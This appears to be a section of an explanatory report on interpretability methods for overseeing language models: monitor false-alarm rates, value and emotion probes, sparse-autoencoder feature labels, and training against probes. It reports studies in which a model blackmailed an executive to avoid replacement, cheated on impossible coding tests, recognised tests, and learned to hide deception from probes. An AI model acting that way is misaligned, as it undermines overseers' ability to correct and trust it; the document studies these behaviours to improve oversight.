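There are about 21 false alarms for every correct one. In a laboratory test with equal numbers of manipulative and harmless conversations, about 98% of the same monitor's alarms would be correct. Jaipersaud and colleagues tested the probe for success on fairly balanced data, with 232 successes and 169 failures in the charity collection, so a company can't use an AUROC from such a test to work out how many alarms to believe.

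If the monitor caught all 100 manipulative conversations, the share of correct alarms would rise only to 4.8%. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 2% to 0.2% would raise it to about 32%. A developer should therefore start by fixing mistakes that affect many ordinary conversations, such as the one about friendly farewells.

With these numbers, a company can use the monitor to choose which conversations deserve a closer look (2,093 out of 100,000), but it should not block conversations or accuse anyone based on the monitor alone. A more expensive model could review the flagged conversations and pass the ones it confirms to people. If this model confirms 80% of the truly manipulative conversations it receives, how much it helps depends on how often it also confirms harmless ones that the monitor flagged by mistake.

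| Stage | Manipulative conversations flagged | Harmless conversations flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor alone | 95 | 1,998 | 4.5% |
| With a reviewer that confirms 5% of the false alarms | 76 | About 100 | 43% |
| With a reviewer that confirms 50% of the false alarms | 76 | 999 | 7% |

The outcome in the last row could happen if the reviewer also mistakes warmth for manipulation. A useful reviewer needs information that the probe lacks, such as whether the frightening claim was true, what the system prompt said and whether the user had asked for a sales pitch. It also needs a written definition of manipulation. Otherwise two reviewers may disagree as often as the annotators did about strategies, and the 43% would depend on the reviewer.

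A second review can't recover the manipulative conversations that the monitor missed, which in this example are 5 of the 97,907 it didn't flag. If the company read 1,000 of the unflagged conversations at random, it would have only about a 5% chance of finding any of the 5. To check the claim that the monitor catches 95% of manipulative conversations, the company would have to add test conversations that people have already judged to be manipulative, and these may be easier to recognise than real ones.

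Counting alarms is also an unreliable way to compare two versions of a chatbot. If manipulation doubled from 1 to 2 conversations in 1,000, the share of conversations flagged would rise from 2.09% to 2.19%. It would rise by almost the same amount if manipulation stayed constant but the new version's friendlier style raised the false-alarm rate from 2% to 2.1%. The company would have to review a sample of flagged conversations from both versions before concluding that the new one manipulates more people.

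## Checking value-laden reasoning from the inside

A chatbot has to weigh values when someone asks who should inherit a house or whether to report a colleague, even if it favours no party and manipulates nobody. Value-laden reasoning means weighing considerations such as harm, fairness, loyalty or authority to reach an answer. Overseers might want to know which consideration determined an answer, because a model that gives acceptable answers for bad reasons may give bad answers when circumstances change.

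A model can relate to a value in three ways:

- It represents loyalty if its activations carry information about loyalty, as they would while it translated a soldier's speech about his regiment.
- It applies loyalty if that information changes its answer, for example when a company tells it to rank job applicants by length of service.
- It endorses loyalty, in the sense used here, if it keeps applying it across roles and instructions that leave the choice open. This describes a stable tendency and implies nothing about conviction.

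Representing a value corresponds to the earlier idea of a decodable construct, and applying a value corresponds to causal use. To show that a model endorses a value, researchers have to find the same causal effect under many different instructions.

### Why a stated reason may not be the deciding one

Suppose a model gives the last place on a training course to the longest-serving applicant and explains that this rewards loyalty. That applicant also had the best test score and was the manager's favourite. Any of these facts could have decided the answer. Models learn from text in which people justify their decisions, so a model can write a plausible justification whatever produced the answer.

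*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi et al., 2026) cites research on two such problems. Models have adapted their moral justifications to the apparent identity of the person asking (moral mimicry), and they have made judgements about specific cases that conflict with general principles they stated.

A researcher can remove one consideration at a time and see whether the answer changes, but only for considerations they have thought of. Reading the model's internals might reveal others. A study of emotion concepts provides the best evidence that something inside a model can change its behaviour without showing in its text.

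### Emotion concepts in a production model

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, a frontier model at the time. Their work is the most developed case of researchers using concepts from the human sciences to study the internals of a production model, although emotions aren't moral values. They note that similar methods could extract many other concepts.

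For each of 171 emotion words, the model wrote 12 short stories on each of 100 topics, without using the word or its direct synonyms. The researchers averaged the activations from the 50th token of each story onwards, then subtracted the average across all emotions to get a vector for each emotion.

The raw vectors sometimes responded to things unrelated to emotion. To reduce this, the researchers removed the main patterns of variation they found in emotionally neutral dialogues.

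In one validation test, a user reported taking Tylenol, a painkiller, and feeling great, and only the dose changed between prompts. When it rose from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, the "terrified" vector's activation rose in the later layers. This is good evidence that the vector responds to more than emotional wording.

The researchers also had the model choose between pairs of 64 activities. It tended to choose activities with higher "blissful" readings more often (a correlation of 0.71) and those with higher "hostile" readings less often (−0.74). They then steered the model with 35 emotion vectors. The better a vector's readings had predicted the model's choices, the more steering with it changed those choices (a correlation of 0.85). The ideology studies have no comparable link between ordinary readings and the effects of an intervention. But a single axis from negative to positive emotion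 could explain much of the emotion result, so it doesn't show that the 35 concepts work separately.

### Blackmail and cheating

In the blackmail test, the model played an email assistant at a fictional company. It learned that another AI system would replace it, and that the executive in charge was having an affair. In the cheating test, the model had to write code that added up a list of numbers within an impossibly short time. It could pass with a shortcut that worked for the evenly spaced numbers in the tests but gave wrong totals for other lists. Using this shortcut is reward hacking, which means passing a test without doing what it is for.

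| | No steering | Towards "desperate" | Away from "desperate" | Towards "calm" | Away from "calm" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail in one scenario | 22% | 72% | 0% | 0% | 66% |
| Cheating on the adding task | 30% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

These pushes were 5% of the typical size of the activations. Across seven impossible coding tasks, the cheating rate rose from about 5% with the strongest push away from "desperate" to about 70% with the strongest push towards it.

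When the researchers steered the model away from "calm", its reasoning included outbursts such as "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT." When they steered it towards "desperate", it cheated on the adding task without any clear sign of emotion in the text, so someone reading the reasoning would have missed the influence. This shows that an added state can affect behavior without being visible in the reasoning, but not how often that happens in ordinary use.

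Two other results suggest that the model uses the "desperate" representation in normal operation. Subtracting the vector lowered the blackmail rate, and prompts that produced more blackmail without steering also had higher readings for "desperate". However, the comparison between prompts covered only six versions, and subtracting a fixed amount, unlike ablation, can push a reading below any level the model would reach by itself. The evidence for causal use is still stronger here than for any of the ideology directions.

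The blackmail rate was also an incomplete measure of bad behaviour. With the strongest push away from "calm", the model often told the whole company about the affair. The researchers didn't count this as blackmail, so an overseer who tracked only that rate could have thought the model's behaviour was improving when it was getting worse.

### What the emotion vectors leave open

The blackmail results come from an earlier version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, because the final version recognised the test so often that it did not blackmail anyone. Sofroniew and colleagues also acknowledge that their vectors probably still contain some artefacts from the stories, and that many other representations affect such complex behaviour. They do not claim that the model feels anything.

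The vectors respond to the emotions of any character, including the user and people in stories, and mostly track whichever emotion is relevant to the next few words. The researchers looked for a more lasting state by training a probe on five kinds of dialogue, some with hidden emotions. Its accuracy ranged from 39% to 83%, compared with about 7% by chance. But the ordinary documents that activated the probe most contained little recognisable emotion, so the researchers concluded that it had probably learned quirks of its training data.

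Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary for general readers, suggests monitoring vectors such as "desperate" for early warning of misbehaviour. Luo Lab's *How Emotions Affect LLMs*, a commentary from Stanford, likewise suggests that "a kind of psychiatric monitoring" could be useful. Such a monitor would have to avoid raising an alarm when the desperation belongs to a user who has just received an eviction notice, or to a character in a novel the model is writing.

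The label may also be wrong. *When Emotion Descriptors Fail* argues that human emotion words can mislead when a vector serves a function with no clear human counterpart, and gives reward hacking as an example. The "desperate" vector became active after failed tests and when the model was using up its token budget, so it might partly measure how few ways remain to finish a task. A monitor could work with either label, but an explanation of why the model cheated would depend on which label is right.

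Studies of smaller models have found similar effects with less control. In *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026), steering changed the behaviour of models with 124 million to 3 billion parameters, but also made some Qwen models produce Chinese tokens. In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), three raters who didn't know the settings agreed that steering had shifted the tone towards joy or anger as intended. The joyful text stayed fluent, but the angry text became incoherent.

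### Directions for moral values

Yu and colleagues looked for moral values directly, in 14 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They used the same five values as the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, but called purity sanctity. They took their labels from a published set of short scenarios sorted by category, which they expanded. As a control, they included scenarios in the same format that broke only a social convention, as wearing slippers to a wedding would. A direction that still separates unfairness from these cases responds to more than rule-breaking.

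The researchers then tested the directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled by moral category. They report that the directions separated the categories much as the labels did, and that steering shifted the models' moral judgements predictably. These results support the claims that the models represent these values and that the directions can change what they write. The paper goes further and contrasts "genuinely internalized" moral frameworks with mimicry. But a model that only imitated people's moral judgements would also need to represent the categories, and steering could change its imitations.

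Even a well-made direction may not measure what its short name suggests. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) describes probes that separate moral sentences from matched neutral ones, with one category covering both fairness and cheating. The probe for that category could give a high score to a sentence about cheating at cards. A higher "fairness" score would therefore mean that fairness was at issue, without indicating whether anyone was being fair.

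### Ethical, political and personality personas

To explain an answer, overseers may need to know which ethical framework influenced it. Cintas, Rateike and colleagues (2025), in *Localizing Persona Representations in LLMs*, examined 14 personas in three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Five personas were ethical (such as utilitarianism, duty-based ethics and moral nihilism), four were political and five were personality traits. For each persona, a language model had written statements and labelled whether they fitted it. The researchers used 300 that fitted and, as a control, 300 that didn't.

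The two groups separated most clearly in the last third of the layers. The researchers searched the last layer of Llama 3 8B for the activations that best marked each persona. The five ethical personas shared 17.55% of the layer's 4,096 activations, while the four political personas shared 9.42%. They suggest that political views have more distinct locations and that ethical views overlap more.

Shared subject matter could also explain the overlap. Duty-based ethics holds that some acts are wrong in themselves, and moral nihilism denies that any are. An activation that marks both may reflect abstract talk about morality more than either view. The study's checks fit this explanation. When the method picked out ethical statements from political and personality ones, 99.6% of its selections were correct. That share was only 44% for picking out duty-based statements from other ethical ones, though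 it was 96% for moral nihilism.

Cintas and colleagues state that they found correlations and did not test whether these activations cause anything. The last layers may also be a poor place to look for causes, just as the late layers were for political slant in Llama 2.

### Social variables in a dictator game

*Computational Basis of Large Language Models’ Decision Making in Social Simulation* (Ma, 2026) tested whether changing a social variable inside a model changes its decision about sharing. Llama 3.1 8B played a dictator game, in which one player decides how much money to give another. In each of 1,000 trials, the prompt randomly assigned the model a gender and an age. It also set whether the model could take money as well as give it, and whether the players would meet afterwards.

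Ma set these labels directly, so they are unusually clear. Random assignment also shows that some of the instructions affected the decision. In the 571 trials where the model calculated the payoffs correctly, the odds of giving something were 2.88 times as high when it could only give, and 2.26 times as high when the players would meet. Gender and age had no clear effect.

Ma then tried to change the effect of gender from the inside. The first step was to compute a vector from male to female personas and remove whatever it shared with the vectors for the other variables. This was the main control. Ma then added only the part of the gender vector that lay along the decision direction:

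added vector = α × (g · d / ‖d‖²) d

Here g is the cleaned gender vector, d is the direction from giving nothing to giving $10, and α sets the strength. Everything before the final d is a single number, so the added vector always points along d or directly against it. The same would be true if g represented age or any other variable. The method therefore pushes directly on generosity, and equally for male and female personas.

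Ma tested 1,891 combinations of layer and steering strength. In 320 of them, gender had a statistically significant effect on giving, and in 315 of those the female persona gave more often. This happened even when Ma steered away from "female", and steering strength was almost uncorrelated with the result. Ma suggests that complex interactions inside the model are responsible.

Chance is a simpler explanation. Without any intervention, the estimated effect of a female persona was 0.211, with a standard error of about 0.186. If that were the true effect and the added vectors did nothing, about 21% of repeated experiments would find a significant positive effect, and almost none would find a significant negative one. Ma found significant positive effects in 16.7% of cases and significant negative effects in 0.3%.

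The number of usable trials tells a similar story. It varied between combinations with a standard deviation of 15.33, and chance alone would give about the same:

√(1,000 × 0.615 × 0.385) ≈ 15.4

One sign of an effect is that the average combination had 615 usable trials, compared with 571 in the single baseline run. Repeating the baseline many times would show whether that run was unusual. Until then, the experiment is weak evidence that anyone can control gender's influence from inside the model.

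### Legal principles in Supreme Court cases

Legal cases come closer to real value-laden reasoning because judges have to choose between principles. In an informal experiment, an independent researcher had Claude Opus 4.5 score 49 landmark US Supreme Court opinions on how much each relied on five principles, including free expression and due process. The researcher then gave the facts of each case to several open models and tried to predict the scores from the models' activations.

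As a control, the researcher repeated the analysis with the scores shuffled between cases. In all but one model family, predictions from the instruction-tuned models beat more than 99% of the shuffled versions. But the labels, which another model assigned, describe the Court's reasoning, and a model may have memorized a case as famous as *Brown v. Board of Education*.

The causal results were mixed. Steering Gemma 2 27B towards a principle introduced that principle into 11 of the 25 opinions the model wrote, but made it less prominent in 4. Steering away from a principle removed it from 5 opinions, but made it more prominent in 7. For *Roe v. Wade*, the model mentioned free expression whichever way the researcher steered. When steered towards free expression, the model mentioned it only to describe it as not directly relevant. So a model steered into mentioning a principle may not be applying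 it.

### Two readings rise over a hospital bed

Suppose a hospital asks a model which of two patients should get the last intensive-care bed. They are equally ill and equally likely to benefit. Patient A has waited longer, but the senior consultant recommends patient B without giving a reason. The model chooses B and calls this a fair decision that follows clinical advice. The model's internal readings for "fairness" and "deference to authority" both rise.

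There are several possible explanations, which need different tests:

| Explanation | Test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The readings reflect the subject of the prompt | Ask the model to translate the case instead of deciding it | Both readings rise just as much |
| Both directions respond to moral stakes in general | Use a life-and-death case with no queue and no consultant | Both readings still rise |
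| "Fairness" registers that A is being passed over | Make both patients wait equally long | The fairness reading falls, though the model still chooses B |
| The model trusts the consultant's expertise, not her rank | Have a senior manager with no medical training recommend B | The model chooses A more often |
| Deference decided the answer, and fairness only appears in the explanation | Replace each reading separately inside the model | Only replacing "authority" changes the choice |
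| The model weighed both values | Replace each reading separately inside the model | Both replacements change the choice |

To prepare for the replacement test, a researcher would run four versions of the case many times. Suppose the model chose B this often:

| | The consultant recommends B | A visitor recommends B |
|---|---|---|
| A has waited longer | 70% | 20% |
| Both have waited equally long | 90% | 50% |

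These made-up results would show that the model responds to both facts. When A has waited longer, for example, the consultant's recommendation adds 50 percentage points compared with the visitor's. But the researcher still wouldn't know whether the "authority" direction carries that influence.

To find out, the researcher would run the original case and replace only the authority reading with its value from the visitor version:

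h′ = h + (s_visitor − s_consultant) u

Here h is the activations, u is the authority direction scaled to length 1, and each s is a reading along u. If the model then chose B 30% of the time instead of 70%, the direction would account for 40 of the 50 points. If the rate fell only to 68%, the probe would have detected the consultant, but the model would have relied mostly on something else. The researcher would also need to compare the result with the effect of random changes of the same size.

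The researcher would do the same for fairness, using the reading from the version where both patients had waited equally long. Using the reading from a version where B had waited longer could miss the effect, because a direction may represent that fairness is at issue but not whom it favours. If the replacement raised the share of B choices from 70% towards 90%, fairness had been counting against B. The model would have applied fairness, but its explanation would have been misleading, because it chose B despite fairness.

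None of these results would show that the model endorses deference to authority. To show that, the researcher would have to repeat the test without the hospital's instructions, in other roles, and in settings such as schools and courts. If the effect appeared only when the hospital told the model to follow senior staff, the hospital could change its instructions, but if it appeared everywhere, the developer would have to address it in training.

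## How loose labels create false assurance

Few people who rely on an internal reading will see the tests in the hospital example. They are more likely to see a short label and a rating, such as "deference to authority: low". If the label is broader than the measurement supports, they may stop looking for a problem that is still there.

### From a feature's name to a cancelled test

Imagine a company checking a customer-service model before release:

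1. A researcher reads the twenty texts that most strongly activate one sparse autoencoder feature. All of them insult immigrants, so she names it "hostility to immigrants".
2. She puts the name in the audit report, next to the feature's average activation on 500 test prompts, which is close to zero.
3. A manager takes this to mean that the model isn't hostile to immigrants.
4. The manager cancels a test that would have compared the model's answers to immigrants with its answers to other customers.

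The audit found only that one feature was rarely active on 500 prompts. If the feature responds only to insults, it would stay inactive while the model politely gave immigrants worse advice, which the cancelled test might have caught.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, describes a similar loop in research on sparse autoencoders, in which people read too much into features, strong claims pass weak checks, and those claims influence the next dataset. The work adds that a researcher may fail to find a clean feature only because of the choice of layer, dictionary size or data.

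### Two measures with the same name

Psychologists use the term "jingle fallacy" for assuming that two measures with the same name measure the same thing. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish results for "political bias", but OpenAI grades single answers for five faults, while Anthropic compares answers to opposing requests. A model could do well on one test and badly on the other. Internal readings have the same problem, since an audit report could use the name "ideology probe" for Tam's probe, trained on tweets, or for one trained on voting scores.

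Labels overlap even more among sparse autoencoder features. In *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, McCann (2026) examined 722 features that experts had labelled by hand in two small models. About 82% shared their label with at least one other feature, and 101 were labelled "plural nouns". Yet the experts' notes show that some of these 101 were active mainly in scientific texts, for example, and others in several languages.

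The usual check on a label can't detect this. A language model reads the label and predicts which texts will activate the feature, and the label scores well if the predictions are right. "Plural nouns" could score well for all 101 features. McCann proposes a harder test, in which the language model has to distinguish texts that activate the feature from texts that activate a similar one. A label that fits both features equally well wouldn't help the model tell those texts apart.

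The 82% figure probably overstates the problem for a typical dictionary. Most of the most common labels concern singular and plural words, so the collection covers a narrow area where overlap is likely. Some features with the same label may also carry the same information at different layers. But an auditor who finds one "flattery" feature inactive still needs to know whether the dictionary contains others.

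### How much a clean result should reassure

The value of a clean result depends on how often the probe catches the trait when it is present. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has a harmful slant, and the probe wrongly flags 10% of models without one. Out of 1,000 such models, 200 would have the slant and 800 wouldn't.

| | Probe detects 90% of slants | Probe detects 30% of slants |
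|---|---|---|
| Slanted models with a clean result | 20 | 140 |
| Other models with a clean result | 720 | 720 |
| Chance of a slant after a clean result | 20/740 ≈ 3% | 140/860 ≈ 16% |

A clean result from the better probe lowers the probability of a slant from 20% to about 3%, while one from the weaker probe lowers it only to about 16%, which is too small a drop to justify cancelling anything.

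The general rule uses odds, which are the probability of a slant divided by the probability of no slant:

odds after a clean result = odds before × (1 − detection rate) / (1 − false-alarm rate)

The fraction is about 0.11 for the better probe and 0.78 for the weaker one. If a probe flags slanted models as often as it flags other models, the fraction is 1 and a clean result is no evidence that a model isn't slanted.

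Both probes could have the name "political slant probe", and the name would not tell a reader which one the auditor had used. Overall accuracy might not help much either, since the weaker probe would still be right about 78% of the models. A single probe can even belong in both columns. It might detect 90% of models that insult one party and 30% of models that leave out one party's best arguments. A reader who considers both detection rates equally likely should end up at 10%, because the average chance of missing a slant is 40%:

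(200 × 0.4) / (200 × 0.4 + 720) = 80/800 = 10%

Suppose the company also has a behavioural test that catches 60% of slanted models, and that it fixes every model that fails a test. With the behavioural test alone, it would release 80 slanted models out of the 1,000. If it replaced that test with the better probe, it would release 20. If it replaced it with the weaker probe, it would release 140, which is 60 more than if it had never bought the probe.

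### Why feature labels are unreliable

A dictionary can contain hundreds of thousands of features, far too many for people to label. Researchers therefore use language models to write the labels and often to check them. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reviewed this process for 16,384 features of Gemma-2-9b. Three experts each judged about 100 features by hand, and a classifier extended their judgements to the rest. By this estimate, the labels described only 45% to 51% of the features well. Most of the others were active on texts with no coherent pattern.

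These percentages are rough, because the classifier often disagreed with a slower review of 233 features. Among the features that the review found to have no coherent pattern, a rule based only on automatic scores accepted 58% as well explained and correctly identified just 10% as lacking a pattern. The experts' sessions correctly identified 67% to 87%. One author and Claude Opus 4.8 did the review, so its judgments are careful but not definitive.

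One expert also found a feature that was active on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", with the arbitrary exception of "state", which a different feature covered. A feature for hostility to immigrants could likewise have an exception for one nationality. Its top examples wouldn't show the gap, and an auditor who checked only that feature could miss hostility towards that group.

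Dictionaries of different sizes also divide concepts differently. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) compared dictionaries with 768 to 98,304 features for the small model GPT-2. Larger dictionaries contained some features with information that the smaller ones had missed entirely, and others that combined several simpler features. For example, the researchers could break an "Einstein" feature into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

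Leask and colleagues use coloured shapes to explain why a larger dictionary may combine features. A dictionary that represents three colours and three shapes separately needs six features, two of which are active for each object. A larger dictionary can have nine features, one for each combination of colour and shape, so that only one is active for each object. Training favours this because it favours having fewer active features. In a political audit, one dictionary might have separate features for "criticism" and "immigration", while another combines them. An auditor looking for a "criticism of immigration" feature would find it only in the second dictionary, although both describe the same model. The researchers conclude that the choice of dictionary size is subjective and that researchers should try several.

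Even when the size is fixed, features depend on the random numbers that start the training. According to *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), individual features vary between training runs, but the larger sets of directions they occupy are reproducible. An auditor may therefore get a more stable result by testing a group of related directions than by relying on one named feature.

*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) suggests that larger dictionaries aren't always easier to interpret in vision models. The researchers made pairs of images that differed in one attribute, such as a bird with a plain or a striped belly. Larger dictionaries matched human descriptions of the images better, but their features could respond less reliably when only the named attribute changed. The results may not hold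 for language, where matched pairs are hard to write.

### When the name is right but the feature has little effect

A correct label can still give false assurance if the feature has little influence on the output. In one ablation test by Guo and colleagues, removing the top-ranked feature on a feature-discovery score barely changed the probability of "Turkish" as the language spoken in Turkey, while removing the 23rd-ranked feature raised it from 0.349 to 0.403.

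The researchers chose this example after seeing their overall results, but they also give a general reason for such mismatches. Ordinary prompts vary the activations in only some directions. An intervention can move the activations in other directions, where the prompts provide no information about how the output would change. An auditor could therefore find perfect correlations and still not know what would happen if the feature changed.

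The measured effect of ablating a feature can depend on the token where researchers switch it off. They usually choose the token where the feature is most active, but that token depends on the dictionary. Noël (2026), in *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, matched similar features across dictionaries that Google had released for the same model. Depending on the pair of dictionaries, only 30% to 48% of the matched features were most active at the same token. In smaller dictionaries that Noël trained, the position of the token accounted for 67% of the variation in measured effects. If an auditor reports that ablating a "partisan" feature had no effect, ablating it at a different token may still have one.

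### Training a model against a reading

Even a good probe can stop being useful if developers train the model to lower the probe's score. In the three-number example used earlier to explain ablation, changing the activations from (3, 1, 2) to (2, 2, 2) lowered the score from 2 to 0. Training could make the same change. If the model's slant depended only on the third number, which is 2 in both cases, the slant would stay the same, even if the score had usually risen with the slant in ordinary texts before training.

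In a similar case, *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) took two small models that complied with harmful requests and trained them to lower a harmfulness probe's score. When the probe stayed fixed, the training penalty fell to zero, but the average harmfulness of the answers remained above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. An auditor who used that probe would have seen clean results from harmful models. If a probe gives every model a clean result, that result leaves the 20% chance of a slant in the earlier example unchanged.

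The results were much better when the researchers kept updating the probe during training, with the models giving fewer harmful answers. In a separate experiment with Qwen3-14B, a score for honesty under pressure rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with one linear probe and to 0.75 with several. After training, new probes could still distinguish harmful from harmless text, with AUROCs of 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 before.

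This is the best evidence here that training against a reading doesn't have to destroy it, but it has limits. The models trained on harmfulness rarely refused a harmful request. One answered a request for bomb instructions with a recipe for a "bomb dish" made with chicken, and many other answers were broken text. The main test of the new probes also used texts from the same source as their training data. It shows that the models still represented harmfulness in those texts, but not that a new probe would catch the harmful answers the models still gave.

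Other experiments suggest that the outcome depends on the training method. In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025), probes still detected toxicity after models were trained on preferences between answers, but models partly evaded the probes when supervised training used the probe's score as a direct penalty. In *The Obfuscation Atlas*, Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues (2026) trained models against deception detectors in a coding task where cheating arose naturally. They found that models can learn to be honest, but can also learn to hide deception.

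A probe may also become less accurate even when nobody trains the model against it. In *The Probe Went Silent*, the blogger bigsnarfdude (2026) cites a result from the same coding experiments for training without a deception penalty. The AUROC of deception probes on material outside the coding task reportedly fell from 0.991 to 0.376, worse than guessing. Developers should therefore retest a probe after any substantial training.

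Choosing between versions of a model can have a similar effect to training against the probe. If a company trains ten slanted versions and releases one that passes, a probe that detects 90% of slants gives it a 65% chance of finding a version to release:

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

This assumes that the probe's errors are independent across versions. If the versions are very similar, the chance is lower. But a reader who sees only the clean result for the released version can't make any adjustment without knowing how many versions the company tried.

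### When an imperfect reading still helps

Behavioural tests have loose labels too. A test of "political bias" may cover only essays, or depend on a grader that misses politely worded slant. The same calculation applies to its clean results, and its detection rate is often just as uncertain. A model may also learn to give answers that satisfy a test without having the tendency the developers wanted. These problems are good reasons to look for evidence beyond the model's answers, but they don't raise the detection rate of any particular probe.

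It is also true that a reading doesn't have to be accurate to be useful. With the weaker probe in the example, 60 slanted models and 80 others would get an alarm:

60 / (60 + 80) ≈ 43%

An alarm from this probe more than doubles the probability that a model is slanted, from 20% to 43%, but a clean result hardly lowers it. A company could reasonably use the probe to decide which models need more testing, as long as it doesn't test the others less. If it added the probe to the behavioural test for every model, and the two tests missed slants independently, it would release 56 slanted models instead of 80.

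A wrong label matters less when it prompts an investigation, because the investigator can correct it. If the label "hostility to immigrants" turns out to cover insults in general, the investigator has still found something worth knowing. But when a reading shows no problem, nobody investigates, so the wrong label goes unnoticed.

### What a report should include

A clean reading is evidence that a trait is absent only if readers can estimate how likely the probe was to miss it.

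| What to include | Why it matters for a clean reading |
|---|---|
| The definition of the trait, and where the training labels came from | Readers can see whether the probe covers the harm they care about |
| The exact model version, layer, and probe or feature | Another feature with the same name may be active |
| How the researchers chose the name, and which similar texts they used to test it | Top examples can hide exceptions and other meanings |
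| The alarm threshold, with detection and false-alarm rates at that threshold | These determine how far the probability should fall |
| The prompts, languages and instructions in the test | A reading may not hold outside them |
| Whether developers trained or selected models using the reading | The probe may no longer detect what remains |
| Which other tests the company ran, and which it dropped | The reading may have replaced a better test |

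The detection rate should be reported with the number of cases tested. If a probe catches 9 out of 10 slanted test models, the observed rate is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 55% to nearly 100%. If the true rate were 55%, a clean result would leave an 11% chance of a slant, compared with 3% at a 90% rate. Ten test models are therefore too few to support the 3% figure.

Reports that a feature has no effect need further details. Noël recommends four practices for ablation results:

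- Give the token positions, and how many the researchers tested for each feature.
- Divide the effect by the size of the change to the activations.
- Leave out special tokens, such as the marker at the start of a text, before averaging.
- Give the range of results across different ways of training the dictionary.

With the same data, the second practice reversed the conclusion of one of Noël's comparisons. Noël audited five published papers and found that none fully reported the positions, though checks may have been done and not reported. The experiments covered only two models from the Gemma family, so the size of these effects in other models is uncertain.

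Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, argue that such measurement choices are part of the evidence for any interpretation. They also note that other parts of a model can partly compensate for an ablated component. An auditor who finds no effect from an ablation should therefore state which other pathways the test could have missed.

A company that followed these recommendations would replace the claim "the model has no political slant" with specific test results. It might report that a named probe stayed below its threshold on 500 English prompts about immigration, and that at this threshold the probe flagged 36 of 40 models trained to give slanted answers on the subject and 6 of 60 other models. It would add that it had not used the probe in training or to choose between versions of the model. A reader who initially thought there was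 a 20% chance that the model was slanted on immigration could then lower that estimate to about 3%, or to about 6% using the low end of the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate. Both figures would apply only to slants that are as easy to detect as those in the 40 test models.

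## Comparison with behavioural evaluation

That company could report its clean reading with every error rate and still have wasted its money, if a test of the model's answers would have led to the same conclusion. An internal reading adds value only if it improves on the best behavioural test that an overseer could run without it:

added value = accuracy with the test and the reading − accuracy with the test alone

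Accuracy here means how well the overseer predicts harmful behaviour that nobody has observed yet, such as slanted answers to next month's users. It could be measured by AUROC or by the number of harmful models caught at a fixed number of false alarms.

A probe's accuracy is a poor guide to how much it adds to a behavioural test. In the earlier example, 200 of 1,000 models were slanted and the behavioural test caught 120 of them. Suppose the company can add one of two probes that raise the same number of false alarms.

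| | Probe A | Probe B |
|---|---|---|
| Slanted models it catches | 130 | 70 |
| Of these, already caught by the behavioural test | 115 | 25 |
| Newly caught | 15 | 45 |

Probe B misses most of the slanted models, but it adds three times as many detections as probe A because it catches more of the models that the test prompts miss. If the money for one probe could instead buy extra test prompts that catch 30 more slanted models, the company should buy probe B but not probe A.

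Published comparisons rarely measure this. Usually a probe and a language model classify the same texts, and the researchers report which made fewer mistakes.

### Activation monitors against language models as judges

A prominent comparison appears in the paper on the "conspiracy theorist" experiment, published in *Science* in February 2026. The paper extracted 512 concepts and found that monitors built on activations were more accurate than language models asked to judge the text. *Aggregate and conquer* (Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the work, gave detailed margins.

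Their monitor is a more elaborate kind of probe. At each layer, the researchers fit a predictor f that can follow curves as well as straight lines. They then work out which directions in activation space it is most sensitive to, by averaging over the n training texts:

M = (1/n) Σ ∇f(xᵢ) ∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ

Here xᵢ is the vector of activations for text i, and ∇f(xᵢ) gives how much the prediction changes with each activation. The researchers refit the predictor with more weight on the directions the prediction is most sensitive to, and repeat the process. Finally, they score each text along the leading directions from every layer and train one more predictor on the combined scores.

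The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of alarms that are correct (P) with the share of real cases caught (R) as 2PR/(P + R). A perfect score is 1. The monitors read Llama 3.1 8B for the four hallucination tasks and Llama 3.3 70B for the other three.

| Task | Best activation monitor | Same Llama model, prompted | GPT-4o, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| False answers to questions (HaluEval) | 0.939 | 0.525 | 0.661 |
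| False statements in general replies (HaluEval) | 0.721 | 0.542 | 0.661 |
| Texts with at least one hallucination (FAVA) | 0.652 | 0.000 | 0.660 |
| Six kinds of query likely to cause hallucination (HaluEval-Wild) | 0.674 | 0.373 | 0.404 |
| Harmful requests to agents (AgentHarm) | 0.850 | 0.426 | 0.127 |
| Toxic chat (ToxicChat) | 0.754 | 0.588 | 0.544 |
| Untruthful answers (TruthGen) | 0.909 | 0.892 | 0.899 |

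The monitors beat GPT-4o by wide margins on four tasks, but score almost the same as it does on FAVA and TruthGen. GPT-4o's results on the two HaluEval tasks are identical in accuracy and F1, which may be a copying mistake. The table slightly favours the monitors because it shows the best of several monitor designs for each task.

A bigger problem is that the monitors learned from labelled examples, about 12,000 for the first task, while GPT-4o received only instructions. The margins therefore reflect both the benefit of reading activations and the benefit of training. Only the ToxicChat comparison includes a text classifier trained for the same benchmark, and it scored 0.772, slightly better than the best monitor. The elaborate method also added little on the first task, where ordinary linear regression across all layers reached 0.931.

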